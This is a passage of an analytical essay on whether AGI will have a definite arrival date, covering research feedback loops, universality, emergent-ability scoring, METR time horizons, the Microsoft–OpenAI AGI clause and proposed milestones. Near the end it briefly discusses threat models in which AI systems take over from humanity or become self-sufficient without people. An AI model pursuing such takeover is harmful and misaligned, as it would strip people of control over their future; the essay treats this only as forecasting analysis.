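Yudkowsky is right about the long run, but after ten rounds the two reactions still look almost the same. How soon they diverge depends on how long a round takes. Neutrons go through many rounds in a second, while a round of AI research might take a month. At one round a month, research would take about 58 years to double with a factor of 1.001, and a little over seven months with a factor of 1.1. So AI research could become self-sustaining on a definite day without any jump in what AI systems can do.

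Human researchers also make a difference, because they keep supplying new work even when the loop couldn't sustain itself. Suppose they do one unit of research a month, and each unit of research, by people or machines, leads to k units by machines the month after. If k stays below 1, the monthly total settles at

1 / (1 − k).

The total is 2 units when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. This supports Christiano, because AI that was mediocre at self-improvement would already have multiplied the pace of research by ten. But the total takes time to build up. If one release raised k from 0.5 to 1.2, AI would skip that stage, and Yudkowsky would be right.

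Yudkowsky also expects the rounds to become very short, since machines might think far faster than people. AI Impacts is more skeptical of the loop, noting that positive feedback loops are common and very rarely go fast enough or far enough to dominate the world, so we need a special reason to expect that this one will. Machines that think a million times faster than people would be such a reason, though they might still have to wait for experiments and new chips.

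"Self-sustaining" therefore has a sharp boundary in the model, though perhaps a slightly blurred one in practice, because we would have to decide what counts as a unit of research. But few people mean "self-sustaining AI research" when they say "AGI". Someone who uses the loop to show that AGI has an exact date must either adopt that definition or explain why a system becomes AGI at the moment the loop becomes self-sustaining.

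### Is general intelligence all or nothing?

Some people think that general intelligence has a sharp boundary. The physicist David Deutsch gives one argument for this in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He describes a "jump to universality", in which a gradually improving system becomes able to do everything of a certain kind after a small change.

A small change to the rules of a number system can remove the limit on which numbers it can write. Roman numerals use separate symbols for different sizes, such as I, X, C and M, so large enough numbers need either a new symbol or a very long string of existing ones. If a digit's position shows its size instead, ten digits are enough to write any whole number, so the system is universal. Deutsch thinks people are universal in a more important way, because they can create an explanation of anything that can be explained. If he is right,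 a machine either has this ability or lacks it.

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety, defended a similar view in an online exchange with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind. Ruthenis compares general intelligence with Turing-completeness, the ability to run any computer program given enough time and memory. A programming language in which every loop must repeat a number of times fixed in advance isn't Turing-complete, but adding a loop that repeats until some condition holds makes it so. Ruthenis thinks an AGI has every feature it needs to work out how to solve problems in any new field, and that a system just short of that is much more limited.

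Shah grants that universality is all or nothing, though he denies that general intelligence as a whole is. He still doesn't expect a jump when AI becomes universal, because he thinks this happens when some fairly steadily rising quantity passes a threshold. That quantity might be the complexity and generality of the rules of thumb a model has learned. He thought it plausible that the language models of the time had already passed that threshold.

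Computers show how Shah could be right. A computer with a Turing-complete design and a hundred bytes of memory can do less useful work than a pocket calculator. More memory and a faster processor make it more useful by degrees, even though its design became universal all at once. Christiano similarly suggested in *Takeoff Speeds* that researchers could already build universal AI if they tried, but didn't bother because it would be very slow.

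Ruthenis expects more than this. He says a system needs the outside world to correct it, for example through trial and error, until it becomes universal. After that, it can build new ideas on its own earlier ones, so its progress sustains itself. Shah agrees that this could create a new feedback loop. But AI already helps researchers build better AI, and he sees no clear reason why the new loop should be much more powerful than the existing ones. Ruthenis answers that thinking is faster than experimenting, and that existing data may contain enough information for many discoveries. He points to protein folding, where AI used existing data to find better methods than people had.

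The AI that succeeded at protein folding was a narrow system. Its success shows that there was more to find in the data, but not that a universal system would suddenly start finding it.

Ruthenis and Shah also discussed how to test for universality. One idea is to train an AI only on what people knew up to a certain date, then see whether it can make the discoveries that came later. Ruthenis objects that if the period after the cutoff is short, the AI might succeed by combining ideas that no one person happened to know all of. If the period runs from 1940 to 2020, most people would fail too. He thinks some period in between might work, but he doesn't know how to choose it. So even if universality has a perfectly sharp threshold, our evidence may be too imprecise to show when an AI crosses it. We would then be ignorant of the date for the same reason we are ignorant of the basketball team's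 minimum height.

In another discussion, Ruthenis proposed testing systems on a new board game about as complex as chess. He expected that a system short of AGI, having only read the rules, would play worse than an average human beginner. A system that passed but didn't then improve itself explosively would count against his view. GPT-6 Astra's success in the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 comes fairly close to this, and no explosive self-improvement has followed. However, Ruthenis said from the start that he would be confident in the test only if the game was different enough from every game the system had seen, and he couldn't say how different it had to be.

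Universality also isn't quite what most people mean by AGI. A machine that took a thousand years to learn a job could be universal, but it wouldn't match people across most cognitive tasks. If AGI requires learning at roughly human speed, it still has borderline cases because "roughly" is vague, even if Deutsch and Ruthenis are right that universality has none.

### When the score jumps and the skill does not

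Some apparent jumps come from the way researchers score tests. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected many tasks on which small language models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' results.

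Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing marking. If a model must get every digit of a sum right to score anything, it can keep scoring zero even as it gets more of the digits right. When they gave partial credit, much of the improvement looked smooth. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one of which required an exact match with the right answer.

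A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model must get all of them right, and its chance of success is the same at each step. If that chance is p, the chance of completing the task is p multiplied by itself ten times:

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.65 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

The first column rises by the same amount each time. In the second column, the first increase is barely visible and the last is 49 percentage points. Someone who tested only the models at 0.80 and 0.95 might think a new ability had appeared suddenly.

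The jump is still real. If the task is running a payroll and one slip means nobody gets paid, an employer cares about the second column. She would have little use for the model at 0.80 but might adopt the one at 0.95 with somebody to check its work. Schaeffer and his co-authors show that the jump needn't come from a sudden change inside the model and that we could have predicted it by marking each step, but they don't show that its effects must be gradual.

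The steep rise doesn't give us a sharp line either. Models with a chance of success at each step between 0.80 and 0.95 would include some that complete the task 20%, 30% or 40% of the time. If we define "can do the task" as succeeding at least half the time, a model crosses that line when its chance at each step reaches about 0.933. Progress across this sharp line is still smooth, and the line comes from our definition.

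Longer tasks make the effect stronger. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.99 has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row, and at 0.999 it has an even chance of completing 693. Sinha and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that small gains in accuracy on single steps can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. They also found that the steps aren't really independent, because models became more likely to make a mistake when they could see their own earlier mistakes, though reasoning models largely avoided this. A real model can also do better than these odds if it notices an error and corrects it.

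Some jumps remain even when we change the marking. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models that differed only in their random starting values. On some tasks the models fell into two groups, one that had learned the skill and one that hadn't, with few in between. Making the models larger gradually changed the share in each group. As with Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov's rusty scales, the probability of each result changes smoothly, but a single model still tends to give one result or the other.

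If the abilities that matter for AGI work like this, a company that trains hundreds of small models could watch the chance of success rise smoothly. But it can probably afford only one or two training runs at the largest size. Partly by luck, it might get M38 from one run and M63 from the next, and AGI would then have an arrival date.

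## How to date AGI when its boundary is vague

If no jump carries AI across the whole borderline range, there will be no single day on which everyone has to agree that AGI arrived. People who want a date can still give a range, agree on an exact line, or date a different event, as they do with nightfall. A walker says that it got dark between six o'clock and half past. British traffic rules start the "hours of darkness" half an hour after sunset, which gives drivers and the police the same time to go by. A photographer may only need to know when the sun will touch the horizon, not when it will get dark.

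### Giving a range

We can date AGI to a range by choosing a definition of it, then finding the last system that clearly doesn't meet the definition and the first that clearly does. In our imaginary series, these are M40 and M60. If M40 appeared in January 2030 and a new model followed every month, M60 appeared in September 2031, and AGI arrived sometime between those two months.

Someone looking ahead has to estimate how long the crossing will take. If the borderline range is W points wide and capability rises by r points a year, the crossing takes W / r years. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the range is 30 points wide on the Epoch Capabilities Index:

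| Rate of progress | Time to cross 30 points |
|---|---|
| 8 points a year, roughly Epoch AI's estimate of the rate before April 2024 | 3 years 9 months |
| 15 points a year, roughly the rate since then | 2 years |
| 90 points a year, six times as fast again | 4 months |

Nobody knows how wide the real range is or where it lies on the index. But the record has already climbed about this far in 22 months, from 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 161.71 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026.

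If progress speeds up partway through the range, we can divide the range into parts and add up the time each part takes. For example, if the first 15 points take a year at 15 points a year, and the next 15 take two months at 90 points a year, the whole crossing takes 14 months.

The ends of the range are also vague, because it is hard to say which system is the last that clearly isn't AGI. But we don't have to place them exactly. If we move each end outwards by 5 points, crossing the range takes eight months longer when progress is 15 points a year, and about six weeks longer when it is 90. It is better to set the ends too far apart than too close together, since "between 2029 and 2033" is true whenever "between 2030 and 2032" is.

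Both ends of a date range for AGI must use the same definition. Some people think a chatbot able to discuss any topic is AGI, while others require a machine that can do every job. If we take the start of the range from the first group and the end from the second, the range may span ten or twenty years, but most of that width will come from the ambiguity of the term "AGI".

### From one-day tasks to one-year tasks

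Most people may find the length of the tasks a system can finish easier to picture than points on an index. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures each system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs to do the task.

Suppose a system with a horizon of one working day is the last that clearly isn't AGI, and a system with a horizon of one working year is the first that clearly is. These thresholds are another illustration, not a proposed definition. A working day is 8 hours and a working year is about 2,000, so the horizon has to grow 250-fold, which is about eight doublings (log₂ 250 ≈ 7.97).

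| Time for each doubling | Time from one-day to one-year tasks |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.7 years |
| 7 months | 4.6 years |

The slower rate is METR's figure for 2019 to 2025, from *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The faster rate is close to the recent rate Anthropic gives in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). So estimates of how long the crossing would take differ by nearly two years between two reasonable readings of the same trend.

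In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Sixteen hours is one doubling above a working day, so METR can't yet reliably track about seven of the eight doublings in our example. We could be well inside the range without knowing how far.

A success rate of 50% may also seem too generous, since few employers would keep an accountant who failed half her assignments. Suppose we required 80% instead, and this cut every system's horizon to a fifth. Systems would then reach both the one-day and one-year marks 2.3 doublings later, or about nine months at four months per doubling, so the crossing would start later but take just as long.

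### How fast progress makes the date more definite

Near the equator, the sun drops almost straight down at about 15 degrees an hour. If we count dusk as the time the sun takes to sink 6 degrees below the horizon, dusk lasts about 24 minutes. In the north of Scotland in June, the sun sinks so slowly and so little that dusk can last until dawn. The word "dark" is equally vague in both places, but someone at the equator can say much more precisely when it got dark.

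How precisely we can date AGI depends on how long AI takes to cross the vague boundary. If the crossing takes ten years, the best available answer may be "some time in the 2030s". If it takes four months, people can say that AGI arrived in the spring of 2030, and few of them will need a more exact date. A jump might not give a much more exact date than fast continuous progress, because if the model that made the jump took three months to train, we could date AGI only to those three months.

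But a fast crossing leaves little time to decide which side of the boundary a system is on. If experts need six months to examine a model and the crossing takes less time than that, they will still be studying the first borderline case when the first clear case appears.

### Vagueness and uncertain forecasts

Forecasters also give ranges of years for AGI, but mostly because they are uncertain when it will arrive rather than because its boundary is vague. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gives AI that can match the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2050. Toby Ord's forecast for AI with transformative effects is even broader. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years after he published it in March 2026.

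These ranges are wide because nobody knows how quickly AI will improve, so an exact definition would hardly narrow them. If AI takes two years to cross the borderline range, moving the line from one end to the other shifts Ord's dates by two years, while his interval is 97 years long.

We can separate vagueness from uncertainty by imagining a historian in 2150 who has complete records of every AI system ever built. She knows exactly how fast AI improved, but if progress was smooth, she still can't name the day AGI arrived. The reason is vagueness, unless epistemicists are right, in which case it is ignorance that no record can remove.

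A forecaster can separate uncertainty from vagueness by making two forecasts, one for the first borderline case of AGI and one for the first clear case. She might give medians of 2032 and 2034. The spread of dates around each median reflects her uncertainty, and the gap between the medians is a rough measure of how long she expects AGI's arrival to remain debatable. This two-year gap matters a great deal to someone who is confident that AGI will arrive within three years, but barely matters to someone with Ord's forecast.

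### The AGI clause

A range of dates is little help when people need a yes-or-no answer. Suppose a forecaster gave a 60% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, and the best system on that day was M50. A common scoring rule squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Her penalty is 0.16 if M50 is AGI and 0.36 if it isn't, so nobody can score her forecast until someone decides whether M50 counts as AGI.

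Contracts raise the same difficulty with more money at stake. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The two companies then needed a way to tell when "pre-AGI" ended. The announcement described an AGI as a system that can master a field to world-expert level, and master more fields than any one person. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the contract, made public as an exhibit in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, instead repeated the wording in OpenAI's charter about outperforming humans at most economically valuable work.

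That definition is vague, so it mattered who would apply it, and the companies changed the arrangement several times:

| When | How the companies would settle whether AGI had arrived | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| By 2023 | OpenAI's board decides | Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms, which covered only pre-AGI technology |
| 2023 agreement, as reported | OpenAI has systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | Microsoft's access to the technology |
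| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an expert panel verifies it | OpenAI's revenue-share payments, and some of Microsoft's rights |
| April 2026 | They no longer need to | Nothing, apparently |

VentureBeat described the first arrangement when the board had six members. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told the magazine that he saw no legal obstacle to a board deciding something so specific, though it was unusual. He thought the conflict between Microsoft's interest in profit and the board's duty to its mission could lead to a "big dispute".

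*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) includes in its chronology the report in The Information that gave the $100 billion figure. The threshold is less exact than it sounds, because the systems only had to be *able* to generate the profits, which is a matter of judgement until they have done so. A program that only placed advertisements might earn $100 billion. Profits also depend on competition, so a system that could do any job might earn very little if a rival gave a similar one away.

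In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. This was fairer than letting OpenAI or Microsoft decide alone, especially as OpenAI could stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel confirmed AGI. But Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that it was unclear how the panel would work or what definition it would use. The panel also had nothing to verify until OpenAI declared AGI, so the official date would have depended partly on when OpenAI chose to do so.

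The new terms already relied less on AGI than the old ones. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 whether or not AGI arrived first. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first.

OpenAI had meanwhile changed its view of AGI. In a March 2025 post quoted by The Decoder, the company said it used to expect a discontinuous moment but now saw the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". The Decoder finds it odd that so much in the contract still depended on a single declaration. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had dismissed companies awarding themselves an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". A contract can set a line within a gradual change, just as a law can say when drivers must turn on their headlights even though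 darkness falls gradually. But the parties need a line that both can apply, and "most economically valuable work" didn't give them one.

In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, had not changed. Two months later, Microsoft announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a cap. Microsoft would keep its licence through 2032, but no longer exclusively. The announcement never mentions AGI. Willison inferred from its wording that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder reported that it was gone. Greg Brockman said in September that the term "AGI" no longer triggered anything in a contract, which supports both accounts.

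A calendar date is exact, and the companies can apply it without consulting experts, but it has no connection with AGI. According to OpenAI's description of its structure, Microsoft had accepted a request to leave AGI "for the Nonprofit and the rest of humanity". By choosing a fixed date, the companies ended the argument over where to draw the line, but gave up the purpose of keeping AGI out of Microsoft's licence. If AGI arrives in 2028, Microsoft will have a licence to it for four years.

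The companies could instead have kept the purpose and made the exact line matter less. OpenAI's revenue share was reportedly about 20%. It could have fallen by one percentage point for each of the twenty permissible lines that OpenAI's best model crossed, from 20% at M40 to 10% at M50 and zero at M60. A dispute over whether M50 counted as AGI would have affected the whole 20% under the old arrangement, but a dispute over whether the best model was more like M50 or M51 would have affected only one point under this one. The companies would still have needed a way to place real models on the scale, which is hard, but a small mistake would have changed the payments only slightly.

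### A percentage score

Tests can set an exact line without leaving the decision to either party. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by comparison with a well-educated adult and test ten broad abilities, including mathematics, reasoning, and long-term memory. Each ability counts for 10% of the total, and 100% represents AGI. They scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%.

We can use the scores to estimate how much the choice of pass mark affects the date. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more, so progress was about a point a month. If that continued, a pass mark of 95% would put AGI about five months later than one of 90%. The last few points might take much longer, though, because a system that has mastered nine of the ten abilities can gain points only on its weakest.

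An average can also hide a serious gap. A system with perfect scores for nine abilities and zero for storing long-term memories would get 90%, but it would forget every client it had met. We could prevent this by requiring at least 90% on each ability. AGI would then arrive on the day the system's weakest ability reached 90%, however good the others already were.

The equal weights are convenient, but there is no neutral reason to prefer them. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that any notion of intelligence contains assumptions about which abilities are desirable, and that people disagree about AGI partly because they want different things for society. If they are right, somebody has to choose the weights, as with the pass mark, because more careful statistics won't produce the correct ones.

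They also warn that once a score becomes famous, researchers chase it for reputation and money. Test questions can leak into the training data, and developers can tune a model to a test's style. A system may then score 95% some time before it has the abilities the test is supposed to measure. An official AGI test would be especially tempting to game, so its designers would probably have to keep the questions secret and replace them often. That would make it harder to compare a score from 2030 with one from 2026.

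### A majority of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and successful forecasters, uses expert agreement instead. In one survey question, it asks whether most members of its expert panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Its definition is demanding, since a system must do better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the median expert gave this an 80% chance and, assuming it happens, expected it in 2050.

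Experts can consider things that a fixed test leaves out, such as a model's tendency to fail at jobs that differ from the test in only one detail. They can also notice when developers have tuned a model to the test. Because the institute asks whether more than half of them agree, the answer is definite even if none of the experts could say where AGI begins.

The date still depends on the voting rule and on how often the panel votes. Suppose one model is released each month, starting with M40 in January 2030, and the share of experts who say "yes" rises by 5 percentage points with each model, from none at M40 to all of them at M60. M51 would be the first to win a majority, in December 2030. If the rule required two thirds, M54 would be the first to qualify, in March 2031. If the institute polled its panel only once a year, in June, it would find 25% in favour in 2030 and 85% in 2031. Under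 the majority rule, it would then have to record June 2031 as the date, six months after the majority had formed.

The result also depends on who is on the panel. If 51 of 100 members say yes, replacing two of those 51 with sceptics reverses the result. Members may also raise their standards as they get used to better machines, so a majority could form, disappear and form again. The organisers would have to decide in advance whether the first majority counts or whether it has to last for, say, two surveys in a row.

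All these choices are arbitrary, but any reasonable line falls inside the borderline range, so choosing one over another can't move the date by more than the time AI takes to cross that range. If the crossing takes four months, spending a year on choosing the line isn't worthwhile. If it takes ten years, the choice deserves a lot of care, and the resulting date reflects the rule as much as it reflects AI.

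### Retiring the term

Helen Toner was one of the six board members in 2023 who would have had to decide when OpenAI had attained AGI. She now thinks people should stop using the term. She says it was useful in the early 2000s, when every AI system did one narrow thing, such as filtering spam, and "AGI" loosely meant something much more capable. Much as Ord does, she compares it to a cloud whose position is clear enough from a distance but not from inside. In her view, the term stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but below human level in most ways.

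Toner's main argument is that the term "AGI" is ambiguous. If AI had progressed evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimp and then a person, a system might have met all the definitions of AGI at about the same time, and the choice of definition wouldn't have mattered much. But AI's abilities are very uneven, so years could pass between the first system that meets an easy definition and the first that meets a hard one. One person may use "AGI" for o3 with access to tools, another for AI that could run civilisation without people, and a third for a conscious machine that works just like a human brain. A range or a pass mark won't help these three agree on a date, because each is trying to date something different.

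She recommends that anyone who expects AGI to change the world should name the particular development that they think will change it, and explain why. She suggests four:

- **Fully automated AI research**, which could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build ever better ones.
- **AI as adaptable as people**, which could cause massive and permanent job losses.
- **Self-sufficient AI**, which would no longer need people for energy, chips or anything else, and so could do without them.
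- **AI that is conscious or otherwise has moral status**, which should change how we treat it.

The milestones people call "AGI" could easily arrive in different decades. A system might automate AI research without being conscious, or put most office workers out of a job while still depending on people to repair its power stations. Someone planning unemployment insurance and someone worried about cruelty to machines need different dates, so a single date for "AGI" would mislead at least one of them.

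Blili-Hamelin and colleagues similarly want AI researchers to pursue several specific goals instead of AGI. They think the shared word creates an "illusion of consensus". Specific goals would also make progress easier to date, since "a system that can read chest X-rays as accurately as a radiologist" is much easier to check for than general intelligence.

Toner still finds "superintelligence" useful for saying that AI has a long way to go, because today's systems are far from meeting any definition of it. But one of her readers replies that misleading definitions of superintelligence are already appearing. If AI keeps improving, people will presumably argue about that word as they do about "AGI".

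### AI that could survive without us

Ajeya Cotra developed the milestone of self-sufficient AI in Planned Obsolescence. She defines it as a population of AI systems, together with their chips, power stations, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

This standard is extremely demanding. To keep running, the systems would have to operate robots that repaired the electricity supply and the buildings that housed the chips. To grow, they would have to mine pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. Eventually they would run short of some material and have to invent a substitute. Cotra thinks such a population might exist by the start of 2031 and more likely than not will by the start of 2036.

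She chose the milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world. AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves, so self-sufficiency has to come before that kind of disaster. But she acknowledges that AI might take control while it still needed people for physical work, and says we shouldn't wait for self-sufficient AI before taking precautions. Her milestone would therefore make a poor deadline for laws meant to prevent a takeover, since the takeover could happen first.

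Its great advantage is that today's systems are clearly nowhere near it. When Dean Ball said that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI and Cotra denied it, they may have disagreed partly about what "AGI" means. But Cotra expects that many people who say AGI is already here would find her ten-year forecast absolutely crazy, and that disagreement would be about what will happen.

The milestone isn't sharp, though. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AI does most of the research and robots do much of the physical work, but people still perform a few tasks and nobody is sure how hard those people would be to replace. The obvious test is to remove all the people, which nobody can do. We could try something smaller, such as leaving a chip factory and its suppliers without staff for a month, but a factory that lasted a month might still break down in the third year because it needed a part that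 only people knew how to make.

We can still give a range for the milestone, from the last date on which the machines would clearly have stopped without us to the first on which they clearly wouldn't have. That range might be short. Cotra expects companies to race to automate their own production once AI can do the work, and she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years within the AI industry.

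### A threshold for making plans

Ord chooses his threshold by asking why people need a date. He wants to know how long they have to do useful work before AI disrupts their plans. So he looks for the point at which AI can cause dramatic changes to civilisation, such as when it could take over from humanity if it had the wrong goals, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the worldwide rate of technological progress.

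Ord uses such a threshold when deciding whether to write a book. He estimates that a book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect, and that there is about a one in five chance that AI will pass his threshold within that time. If the book would be worthless in that case and unaffected otherwise, its expected value is 80% of what it would have been. The calculation doesn't require an exact threshold, because moving it by a few months would change the one in five chance only slightly, and Ord's uncertainty about the pace of AI progress is far larger than that change.

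One reader objected that Ord had replaced one vague milestone with three. People might argue for years about whether AI "could take over", as they have about whether it is AGI. It is also unclear how to tell whether someone is permanently unemployable or merely unemployed. AI might double the rate of technological progress long before it put half of the population out of work, so the three milestones could have very different dates. The reader predicted that these milestones, like AGI, would become less useful as we got closer to them.

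Ord agreed that his examples were vague and might not all happen at the same time, but he said he knew of no exact, checkable definition that would serve the same purpose. Forecasters sometimes ask when AI will be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Anyone planning around that date also has to forecast how it relates to the date they care about, such as the deadline for making AI safe. The last few jobs needed to reach 99% could delay the date by years without making AI any less powerful, perhaps because the law requires a human to take responsibility for some decisions or because some clients insist on talking to a person.

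The problem with the last 1% is real, but it comes mostly from choosing 99%. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Suppose the share of remote jobs that AI can replace follows the curve

1 / (1 + e^(−t))

where t is the number of years since the share reached one half. Going from 50% to 51% takes about two weeks. Going from 98% to 99% takes more than eight months, about eighteen times as long. If a few jobs remain closed to AI for legal reasons, the curve may never reach 99% at all. Someone who wants an exact criterion should therefore put it near the middle of the curve, where a small change in the line makes very little difference to the date.

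This doesn't answer Ord's other point. Forecasters could eventually settle when AI became able to do half of remote jobs, but a government that wanted to know how long it had to prepare would still have to ask whether the danger begins at that point or well before it.
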